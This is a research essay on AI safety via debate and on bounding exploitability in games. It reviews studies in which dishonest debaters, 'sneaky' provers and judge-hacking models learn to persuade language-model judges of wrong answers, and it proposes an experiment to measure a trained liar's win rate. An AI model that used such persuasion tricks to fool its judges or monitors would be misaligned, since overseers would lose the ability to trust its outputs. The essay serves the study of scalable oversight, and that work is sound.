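In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts, using models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained Bob, the estimator, on a stronger model's verdicts, and Alice, the prover, by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative.

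Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not reliably produce good strategies under this kind of training. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because the prover, Alice, barely changed. Her divergence from her starting model stayed almost flat, and in the main runs, which lasted up to 100 rounds, the program updated her only every fifth round, or at most 20 times. Her results are therefore little evidence of how well a trained liar would do.

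### What self-play leaves out

Assigning sides in a debate makes it easier to see who lied. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the passages the debaters quoted.

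The debaters started from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then trained on debates between copies of themselves. At each turn, the program sampled two speeches for the same side and played the debate to the end from each. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, then raised the probability of the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

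Because there are two possible answers, the judge's accuracy is also the honest debater's win rate. It averaged 77% across versions of the debaters from different stages of training, so the dishonest side won 23% of debates. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the only earlier attempt to train debaters for this purpose, by Anthropic in 2023, had not improved judges significantly.

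The honest and dishonest debaters were copies of one model and improved together, so the 4 points were measured in self-play and do not estimate exploitability. The next table gives invented win rates for the dishonest debater in every pairing of an untrained and a trained debater.

| | Untrained dishonest debater | Trained dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained honest debater | 25% | 45% |
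| Trained honest debater | 8% | 21% |

Self-play would show only the liar's success rate falling from 25% to 21%. It would not show that the rate rises to 45% when the liar is trained and the honest debater stays fixed.

Arnesen and colleagues already have debates of this kind. In their tournament, every pair of versions argued each question twice, swapping sides in between. The fully trained model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, but wins were decided by the judge's average confidence over both debates, so this figure combines honest and dishonest performance. Scoring only the debates in which the later version argued the dishonest side would give a lower bound on $W(h)$, the best possible win rate for a dishonest debater against the earlier honest version $h$. The bound might be loose, because the later version had not trained specifically to beat the earlier one.

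Their comparison with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, also limits what we can conclude from the debates. The judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant, and 75% of the time after reading two who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. It was right only slightly more often after a debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading both sides, and refutation, which Irving and colleagues' proposal relies on, had little effect on these verdicts.

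### How small a budget best-of-N is

Before this, researchers had strengthened debaters without training them, usually with *best-of-N*, in which the model writes $N$ versions of a speech and a selector keeps the most persuasive. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used this method, along with critiques to improve speeches, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their questions were about the same collection of stories, and their judges included both people and weaker models. The judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, although Arnesen and colleagues find the trend ambiguous for the strongest models.

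*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with consultancy on several kinds of tasks, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones. When the debaters used best-of-N, a model picked the most persuasive speech. Debate beat consultancy, but the paper calls consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did not significantly beat a judge that answered without help or the article. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a co-author of the self-play study, adds that debate did not improve results on knowledge tests such as GPQA and MMLU.

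A later experiment without training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), may explain some of the mixed results. Kenton and colleagues report that debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

Neither of the 2024 studies froze an honest debater while strengthening a dishonest one. If they had, best-of-N would still have been a weak responder. Rank every speech the model might write by the share $u$ of its ordinary output that the selector likes less. For a single speech, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $N$ speeches, the probability density is $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence from the base model, which measures how far the selected speeches depart from its ordinary ones, is the average logarithm of that density:

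$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Ties between speeches can only make it smaller. For $N=16$, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The limit applies to each speech, so a debater who selects three speeches this way can depart by up to 5.5 nats over the debate.

Best-of-N can make a speech at most $N$ times as likely. If the model uses a trick once in a million speeches, best-of-16 uses it in at most 16 per million. $N$ would have to be about 690,000 for the trick to appear among the samples half of the time. A model trained to use the trick every time would be 13.8 nats from the base model. On average, the best of 16 speeches ranks above 94% of the model's ordinary output, so best-of-16 measures how persuasive the model's better speeches already are. Selecting these speeches can win many more debates if good speeches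 are common, but it is a poor way to find a rare weakness.

### The nearest thing to a budget curve

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, varied each side's budget separately in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored every combination. The 28 problems included programming tasks, grid puzzles and formal proofs. Generating the text cost about $500 per problem.

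The same pool of samples can imitate any smaller budget. If a pool contains $K$ critiques and the selector's ranking runs from 1 for the worst to $K$ for the best, then drawing $m$ critiques with replacement and keeping the best one selects the critique of rank $r$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{K}\right)^m-\left(\frac{r-1}{K}\right)^m$$

Arcadia could therefore raise the critic's budget while keeping the solver's the same. Adding a critic generally improved the solver's accuracy, but giving the critic a larger budget made essentially no further difference. The researchers say this doesn't settle whether stronger critics help. The effect of large budgets is also hard to measure this way because, with 50 critiques and $m=20$, the top critique alone gets a third of the weight, so the result depends heavily on one sample.

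Accuracy can also stay the same while the dishonest win rate rises, because the solver's choice depends only on how its solutions rank after criticism. If a stronger critic lowered the judge's confidence in correct and wrong solutions alike without changing their order, the solver would pick the same solutions, but many correct ones might now lose their debates.

Arcadia's samples could show whether this happens. The critic had instructions to argue that every solution was wrong and never concede, so it was dishonest whenever the solution was correct. Those solutions stayed the same as the critic's budget grew. Averaging the judge's verdicts over the correct solutions for $m=1,2,4,\ldots$ would give a budget curve for a dishonest critic, though only up to about two nats per critique. Without the optimized rebuttals, the experiment needs about 2,550 samples per problem instead of 52,550. If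 each sample costs about the same, that is roughly $25 per problem.

This kind of selection can also reward a critique that reaches the right verdict with wrong arithmetic, as one published example shows. A program used a guessed formula for the average length of a random walk that must visit every point of a star-shaped network. For three points in a line, with the walk starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. A weak critique calculated 6 and concluded that the formula passed this test, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The judge preferred a critique that said the answer was 4, which reduced that chance to about zero. Arcadia presents this second critique as a successful counterexample.

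### Fooling a judge when nobody argues back

Training a liar is simpler when there is no honest opponent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with their reasoning suppressed, using as the reward the verdicts of a language model judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%, so at least 74 of every 80 wrong answers passed, a dishonest win rate of over 92%. Judges from other model families also accepted these wrong answers, and a strict panel of three families still accepted 55% of them.

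Some researchers have trained the judge as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) alternated between training a small judge and training a larger model that wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The larger model earned its reward for convincing the judge of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the judge learned from a mixture of solutions by earlier versions of the larger model.

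Kirchner and colleagues then tested the judges with separate models trained only to be sneaky, and counted how many training steps each needed to fool the judge. Later judges were harder to fool. This is close to a budget curve, but it measures the weakness of a judge who reads only one side, whereas in a debate an honest opponent could point out the sneaky solution's mistake. People with limited time also became worse at spotting wrong solutions as the sneaky model improved, so the attacks did not just exploit quirks of a small judge.

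*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) uses arguments for both sides to train a judge to decide whether a video is a scam. For each training video, the method keeps one of the candidate debates that most raised a model's belief in the wrong label, and trains a debater on both sides' arguments. The judge then trains partly on debates written by a debater that was trained on the other half of the videos. This keeps the judge from learning from arguments that are unusually good only because the debater has already seen the answers. The debater learns both positions with the same weights, so here too there is no fixed honest side.

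### Do honest debaters gain more, or have liars barely tried?

In studies by Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues, the judge became more accurate when both sides received the same optimization, so the honest side must have gained more from it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a consistent finding, that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed. According to the paper, this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim is true, further training might widen the honest side's lead.

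But a model's handicap when it argues against its own beliefs may come from earlier training to be honest, and if so, training it to lie could remove the handicap. None of these experiments gave a lying model much chance to overcome it. Arnesen and colleagues' settings aim to make a speech that raises the judge's confidence from 50% to 90% about $e^{14\times0.4}\approx270$ times as likely, relative to one that leaves it at 50%. A trick that the model initially used once in a million speeches would therefore still appear in only about 270 per million. The model was also unlikely to discover such a trick, because the two rounds of training compared about 30,000 sampled speeches, so the trick had only about a 3% chance of appearing among them.

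At small budgets, the evidence favours the honest side, at least in reading comprehension, where a debater can quote the text. There is very little evidence at larger budgets, and it favours the liar. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them, and their critic without a word limit did so quickly. Judge accuracy in self-play can't settle which side larger budgets favour, just as KataGo's results against ordinary opponents could not reveal the ring attack.

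### The missing experiment

A proper test needs questions with known answers, say 2,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing the best responder and another 1,000 for the final score. With 1,000 scoring debates, a measured win rate of 30% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train an honest debater that always defends the correct answer, using a varied set of dishonest opponents, until it stops improving. Then freeze it, along with the judge and the rules.
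2. Start a dishonest debater from the same base model. Assign it a false answer in every debate and reward it only when the judge accepts that answer.
3. Measure its win rate with a prompt alone, with the best of 16 and 256 speeches, and after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 reinforcement-learning updates.
4. Repeat the training with five random seeds and several strengths of KL penalty, including none.
5. Choose the best responder at each budget, then score it once on the final 1,000 questions.

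The dishonest debater should also see the correct answer. Otherwise, a low win rate might only mean that the debater didn't know what to hide. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives its sneaky model the correct answer, so the model can avoid it without having to solve the problem.

Some runs should start from a model with no honesty training, and others should face weaker honest debaters first. In Go, responders that had failed became successful when they trained against weaker opponents first. The judge should vote several times on each debate, because *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a weak judge can give a very noisy training signal.

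If the curve is flat, the researchers still need to know whether the dishonest debater could have found a weakness. They could plant one by training a copy of the judge to accept any argument containing a certain rare phrase, then see how much training the debater needs to discover it. They could also compare the debater with known rhetorical strategies. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) inserts such strategies into debates with known answers to see whether they sway human judges. A dishonest debater that does worse than the best of these strategies has not trained enough.

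A rising curve would show that the frozen honest debater can be beaten, but not whether better honest play could have prevented the losses. To find out, the researchers should freeze the strongest liar and train the honest debater against it with the same budgets, then train a new liar against the improved debater. If the dishonest win rate falls and stays down, the honest debater's mistakes were the main problem. If new liars keep winning through several rounds, as the ring attackers did in Go, the problem is more likely to be the judge or the rules.

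Finally, the researchers should repeat the scoring with human judges, because people may respond to debate differently than weaker models do, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates. A liar that wins 60% of debates judged by a small language model might win far fewer judged by people, or it might have learned tricks that work on both.

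## How do the estimates compare with theoretical upper bounds?

A responder's winnings against a target give a lower bound on the target's exploitability. For some strategies, theory also gives an upper bound. One such bound follows from the KL penalty used to train DeepNash and many language models. Others come from the regret an algorithm has accumulated, or from a certificate that covers only part of the game. In large games these upper bounds are usually too high to rule anything out, and neural network training rarely meets their assumptions.

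### What a KL penalty guarantees

Suppose each player pays $\tau$ for every unit of KL divergence between its policy and a fixed reference policy. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference $\rho$, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

In a KL-regularized equilibrium, neither player can raise its payoff minus its penalty by changing policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* that magnetic mirror descent (MMD) converges to such an equilibrium exponentially fast when it has exact payoffs. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, the equilibrium is a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from the 1990s for players who know their payoffs only imperfectly.

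Let $\pi$ be the equilibrium, and let player $i$ consider some other policy $\pi_i'$ while the opponent $j$ stays put. The switch cannot raise the penalized payoff, so

$$u_i(\pi_i',\pi_j)-\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi_i'\,\|\,\rho_i)\le u_i(\pi)-\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\rho_i)$$

Move the penalties to the right-hand side. The equilibrium policy's own divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only make that side larger:

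$$u_i(\pi_i',\pi_j)-u_i(\pi)\le\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi_i'\,\|\,\rho_i)$$

No deviation gains more than $\tau$ times its divergence from the reference. If one did, its gain would exceed the penalty, and the player would already have switched to it.

When the reference is uniform over $|A_i|$ actions, no policy is further from it than $\ln|A_i|$, the distance of a policy that always picks the same action. Adding the two players' limits gives

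$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)\le\tau\,(\ln|A_1|+\ln|A_2|)$$

A weaker penalty tightens the bound but slows the algorithms. In *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) find approximate Nash equilibria by solving the penalized game with a small $\tau$. The number of steps their algorithms need grows in proportion to $1/\tau$, apart from logarithmic factors.

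### The coin game with a penalty

Take the coin game from the first section, with $\tau=1$ and fair coins as references. At the regularized equilibrium, the odds of an action against another are $e$ raised to the difference between their payoffs. If the row player shows heads with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, this means

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{5q-2},\qquad\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{2-5p}$$

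The solution is $p=48.9\%$ and $q=39.1\%$. A row player who switched to tails would earn 0.218, and a column player who switched to tails would limit the row player to 0.023. The true NashConv is the difference, 0.195. If the two responders each played tails only 80% of the time, the estimate would be 0.098, half the true value. The upper bound is $2\ln 2\approx1.39$, seven times the true value.

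The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible payoffs. At an exact regularized equilibrium, the gain from switching to a particular action $a$ is actually

$$\tau\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)\right]$$

The column player's equilibrium policy shows tails 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% in the reference policy. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.197 and the policy's divergence from the reference is 0.024, so switching to tails gains the difference, 0.173. The same calculation gives 0.022 for the row player, for a NashConv of 0.195. When each player makes a single decision, the players' probabilities are enough to calculate NashConv without a responder, as long as training is known to have reached the regularized equilibrium.

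Maximizing that expression over all possible payoffs also gives a tighter general bound. A player can gain at most $0.28\tau$ with two actions and $2.63\tau$ with 100, compared with $0.69\tau$ and $4.61\tau$ under the simple bound. The simple bound is therefore within a factor of two or three of the worst case, and most of the remaining looseness in the coin game comes from its mild payoffs.

### Penalties add up over a game

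In a longer game, the total gain from a new strategy is the sum of the gains at each decision it reaches. If the reference is uniform, each gain can be as large as $\tau$ times the logarithm of the number of legal actions.

In the DeepNash paper, Perolat and colleagues set the penalty strength to 0.2. They encode every action as one of the board's 100 squares, and a move takes two actions, one to pick a piece and one to pick its destination. With 100 legal actions and a uniform reference, one decision by each player gives a bound of $2\times0.2\times\ln100=1.84$. Two decisions each give 3.68, which is useless because NashConv can't exceed 2 when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Setting up the pieces takes each player 40 decisions, with one fewer free square each time, so that phase alone brings the bound to $2\times0.2\times\ln(40!)\approx44$.

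DeepNash also adds each player's penalty to the opponent's reward. In a game with several moves, a player might gain by steering the opponent into situations where the opponent's penalties are high, so the bound on a single player's gain needs an extra term. That term cancels when the two players' gains are added, so the bound on NashConv still holds.

The bound also depends on what the penalty applies to. Sokota and colleagues note that penalizing each decision and penalizing the choice of a complete strategy generally lead to different equilibria. Suppose a player has ten information states with two actions in each, and passes through two of them in any one game. With a penalty per decision, the player can gain at most $2\tau\ln2\approx1.4\tau$. If the penalty instead applies to the choice of a complete strategy, with a uniform reference over all 1,024 deterministic strategies, the limit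 is $\tau\ln1024\approx6.9\tau$, because the penalty also covers choices at information states the game never reaches.

The accumulation is a problem in actual play as well as in the proof. A network's probabilities never reach zero, so DeepNash had a small chance of making an obvious mistake at every turn. Perolat and colleagues explain that an opponent could avoid captures and make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash made a mistake they could profit from. A mistake with a probability of 0.1% per decision is more likely than not to happen within 700 decisions. Late in training, Perolat and colleagues addressed this by removing probabilities below 3% and rounding the rest to one of 32 levels.

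### What changes when the reference moves

The figure of 44 is not a bound on DeepNash's exploitability, since DeepNash repeatedly resets its reference. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, prove that such resets lead to a Nash equilibrium of the real game. The first three rounds in the coin game, with $\tau=1$, look like this:

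| Round | References (heads) | Equilibrium (heads) | True NashConv | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 48.9%, 39.1% | 0.195 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 48.9%, 39.1% | 43.2%, 35.4% | 0.155 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 43.2%, 35.4% | 39.0%, 36.6% | 0.099 | 1.88 |

The bound gets worse as the strategies improve because once a reference makes heads unlikely, a deviation to heads has a larger divergence. Someone who doesn't know the best response has to allow for that larger divergence.

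The exact formula for the gain is more informative here because it depends on how far the equilibrium moved from its latest reference. If the equilibrium has not moved, every logarithm is zero and no action yields a gain. A fixed point of the whole procedure is therefore a Nash equilibrium, whatever the value of $\tau$.

This would be hard to check in Stratego. In a 500-move game, each player makes 250 moves and about 500 decisions, two per move. Suppose the last round of training had raised no action's probability by more than 1%, which would look like complete convergence. With $\tau=0.2$, the remaining gains could still add up to $0.2\times500\times0.01=1$ per player, and the NashConv bound would be 2, its maximum. By the published schedule, DeepNash went through roughly 160 references in 7.21 million learning steps. The proof concerns the limit of an infinite sequence of exact equilibria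 and gives no figure for the 160th approximate one.

*NashDreamer* states that R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, whereas MMD's exploitability with a fixed reference stays bounded away from zero. The claim about MMD is slightly too strong, because in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the uniform reference is itself the Nash equilibrium and the penalty does no harm. In the coin game with $\tau=1$, however, MMD's exploitability would stay at 0.195 no matter how long it trained.

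### Arguments instead of moves

The same kind of penalty applies to language models, but they have too many possible actions for a bound based on that number to be useful. The bound can instead use the reference model's probability of writing a particular text, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose a debater is at a regularized equilibrium with $\tau=0.05$, and the reference model assigns an argument a log-probability of −300, which is not unusual for a passage of a hundred words or so. Always making that argument has a divergence of 300 from the reference model, so the bound on the gain is $0.05 \times 300 = 15$. This bound is uninformative because win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gain can never exceed 1.

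The bound is lower for a class of arguments. Suppose many wordings of the same trick work equally well and together make up one in 10,000 of the reference model's outputs. The debater can deviate by sampling from the reference model and keeping only these wordings. That policy has a divergence of $\ln10{,}000\approx9.2$, so the gain is at most 0.46. If the trained debater wins half of its debates, a trick this common can win at most 96% of the time.

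This bound is weak. It implies that a class of arguments could gain $g$ only if it makes up at most $e^{-g/\tau}$ of the reference model's output, which is about 1.8% for a gain of 20 percentage points. The equilibrium therefore rules out gains this large from common tricks but not from rare ones. The trick in the debate section that the model used once in a million debates is far rarer than 1.8%, so the bound would not have ruled it out.

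Safety arguments would need a much closer approximation to equilibrium. In the earlier example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the guarantee of 95% correct answers required an equilibrium exact to within 0.0000024. For the KL bound to guarantee this precision, even against tricks as common as one in 10,000, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.00000026. A penalty that weak would do almost nothing to keep the model's text sensible.

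### Bounds from regret

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) offers a different guarantee. Over $T$ rounds of self-play, a player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout:

$$R^T_i=\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_i(\pi_i',\pi_j^t)-u_i(\pi^t)\big]$$

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds of the coin game the row player has shown heads 41% of the time and the column player 38%, and the row player has won 0.20 per round. Always showing tails would have earned the row player 0.24, so its average regret is 0.04. The column player could have held the loss to 0.18 with tails, a regret of 0.02. Now let each player use its *average strategy*, which picks one of its past strategies at random before the game and sticks to it. A best response to the column player's average earns 0.24, one to the row player's average holds it to 0.18, and NashConv is the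 difference, 0.06. That equals the sum of the average regrets, and the same is true in every two-player zero-sum game:

$$\text{NashConv}(\bar\pi)=\frac{R^T_1+R^T_2}{T}$$

Regret is hard to compute in a large game because its definition includes a maximum over strategies, and finding the best single strategy in hindsight is another exact best-response calculation. CFR avoids this calculation by tracking a separate regret at every information state. The positive parts of these local regrets add up to an upper bound on the total regret, and the algorithm reduces them all.

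The worst-case guarantee can also be used, and it needs no tracking. It bounds average regret by a quantity that falls as $1/\sqrt T$ but starts very high. According to *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020), bounds of this type grow at least in proportion to the number of information states. Leduc hold'em has 288, so after 1,000 iterations such a bound is about $288/\sqrt{1000}\approx9$, before multiplying by the size of the bets. *BluffJAX* measured an exploitability of about 0.00001 for CFR+ after 1,000 iterations, so the bound is correct but nearly a million times too high.

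Neural versions of CFR lose even this guarantee. They cannot store a regret for every information state, so they use a network to predict regrets from sampled games. Rudolph and colleagues explain that the most direct method has to give large weights to rare sequences of moves, which makes the training signal very noisy. Perolat and colleagues add that the guarantee applies to the average strategy, which requires either keeping every past network or training another network to imitate the average. In either case, the true regrets of the strategy actually played are unknown.

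### Certificates

*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) develops upper bounds that hold however the strategies were found. A *certificate* consists of a strategy for each player and a partly explored game tree. Where exploration stopped, the tree records only the lowest and highest payoffs that could follow. To check the certificate, a program computes each player's best response, assuming that every unexplored branch gives the deviating player the highest payoff recorded for it. The combined gain is an upper bound on NashConv in the full game. The check takes time proportional to the size of the certificate, and the bound holds whatever the players do in the unexplored parts.

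Suppose the row player in the coin game has a third option, standing the coin on its edge, whose payoff is unknown but never more than 0.1. If both players show heads 40% of the time, the row player averages 0.2 from heads or tails and at most 0.1 from the edge. The pair of strategies is an exact equilibrium, and we can know this without exploring the third option. If the upper bound on the edge's payoff were 0.5 instead, the certificate would guarantee only that NashConv is at most 0.3.

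Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm starts with an almost empty tree, solves it, and expands the branches that optimistic players would enter. The table shows the share of each game that the algorithm expanded to certify zero exploitability, and the share left after removing the unnecessary parts.

| Game | Nodes in the tree | Certificate found | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, nothing hidden | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
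| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, prizes in random order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc hold'em allows unlimited raises, so the game is infinite. The counts in the table cover only the part with at most twelve raises in a row, and the algorithm never needed to go beyond that part.

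Hidden information makes certificates much larger. In a game without hidden information or chance, a certificate can be as small as roughly the square root of the size of the game tree. Zhang and Sandholm prove that this reduction is not always possible, using a repeated coin-matching game in which only one player learns the results during play. The other player has to keep randomizing and every sequence of past moves stays relevant, so even an approximate certificate must contain nearly the whole tree.

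Exploring only a small percentage of the tree doesn't help much when the tree is very large. Three per cent of the competition's no-limit hold'em game would still be about 10^163 states. Neural agents are also hard to certify because they give some probability to almost every action. When an equilibrium never uses most actions, the checker can skip whatever follows them. With a neural agent, it must explore the branches that follow rare actions or assume their worst-case values.

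In Zhang and Sandholm's second paper, the checker needs only a simulator that plays complete games, rather than the ability to look up arbitrary positions, and the certificate holds with high probability. By their formula, after 10,000 games the uncertainty about a single two-way chance event at the start of the game still adds about 3% of the payoff range on each side. The guaranteed gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of games, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. In a four-card Goofspiel with 54,421 nodes and a Leduc game with 166,366, they obtained guarantees better than the trivial ones from fewer games than the tree has nodes.

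### Which assumptions neural training breaks

The KL bound applies to an exact equilibrium of the penalized game, and a trained network is at best near one. If each player could still raise its penalized payoff by $\delta$, the bound on NashConv would rise by $2\delta$. That correction would be enough if we could bound $\delta$, but doing so means finding a best response in the penalized game, which is as hard as the problem the KL bound was meant to avoid. A flat learning curve does not bound $\delta$ either.

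The proof also assumes sensible behaviour in every position an opponent can steer the game into, including those that self-play seldom reaches, such as KataGo's rings. A guarantee for a network's raw policy doesn't carry over to DeepNash's filtered moves or Ataraxos's search. Similarly, *NashDreamer* inherits the convergence guarantee of whatever algorithm trains inside its learned model of the game, but that guarantee assumes an idealized model that real training only approximates.

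### Reading the two numbers together

Published results for large games almost never compare a responder's estimate with a numerical upper bound. *NashDreamer* reports estimates and includes a convergence theorem, but the theorem gives no numerical bound. Rudolph and colleagues compute exact exploitability for agents trained with penalties but do not compare it with the penalty's bound. Zhang and Sandholm plot the guaranteed gap alongside the true gap in games small enough to calculate both.

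We can compare some of these results with theoretical bounds. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a player tries each cell at most once, so they make at most nine decisions, each with one fewer option than the last. With uniform references, the KL bound on exploitability, taken as half of NashConv, is $\tau\ln(9!)\approx12.8\tau$. Rudolph and colleagues found that penalties $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.2 worked best. At 0.05, the bound is 0.64, while the exact value they report for MMD is about 0.14. At 0.2, the bound is 2.56, which is uninformative because exploitability in this game can't exceed 1.

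An estimate below a theoretical upper bound does not confirm the bound, because weak responders can underestimate NashConv. If the bound is 0.05, they could produce an estimate of 0.03 even for a badly trained target whose true NashConv is 0.8. Trusting the bound requires evidence that its assumptions hold.

An estimate above the bound is much more informative. The responder's winnings don't depend on the theory's assumptions, so if they exceed the bound by more than chance can explain, one of those assumptions is false. For example, suppose the players in the coin game with $\tau=0.1$, where the bound is 0.139, still toss fair coins because training has barely begun. A row responder that shows heads 80% of the time and a column responder that shows tails 80% of the time give a NashConv estimate of 0.3, so the players cannot be at the regularized equilibrium. The excess also measures how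 far they are from that equilibrium, since together they could still gain at least 0.16 in the penalized game.

The same test applies to the NashConv of 0.732 that *NashDreamer* estimated for MMD in 13-card Goofspiel. The bound for this game is $2\tau\ln(13!)\approx45\tau$, which is below the estimate only if $\tau$ is less than 0.016. If the penalty is any stronger, MMD could have converged perfectly, with the penalty causing all of the exploitability.

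The test is far more sensitive when it uses the responder's own divergence instead of the largest possible one. A gain of $g$ from a policy at divergence $D$ shows that training has not reached its own equilibrium whenever $g>\tau D$. Responders that stay close to the reference are the most useful for this, even if they win little. For example, picking the best of 16 speeches from the reference model requires no responder training and has a divergence of at most 1.8. With $\tau=0.05$, it should raise a debater's win rate by no more than about 9 percentage points over the trained policy. If it raises the rate by 15 points, training stopped short of its own equilibrium.
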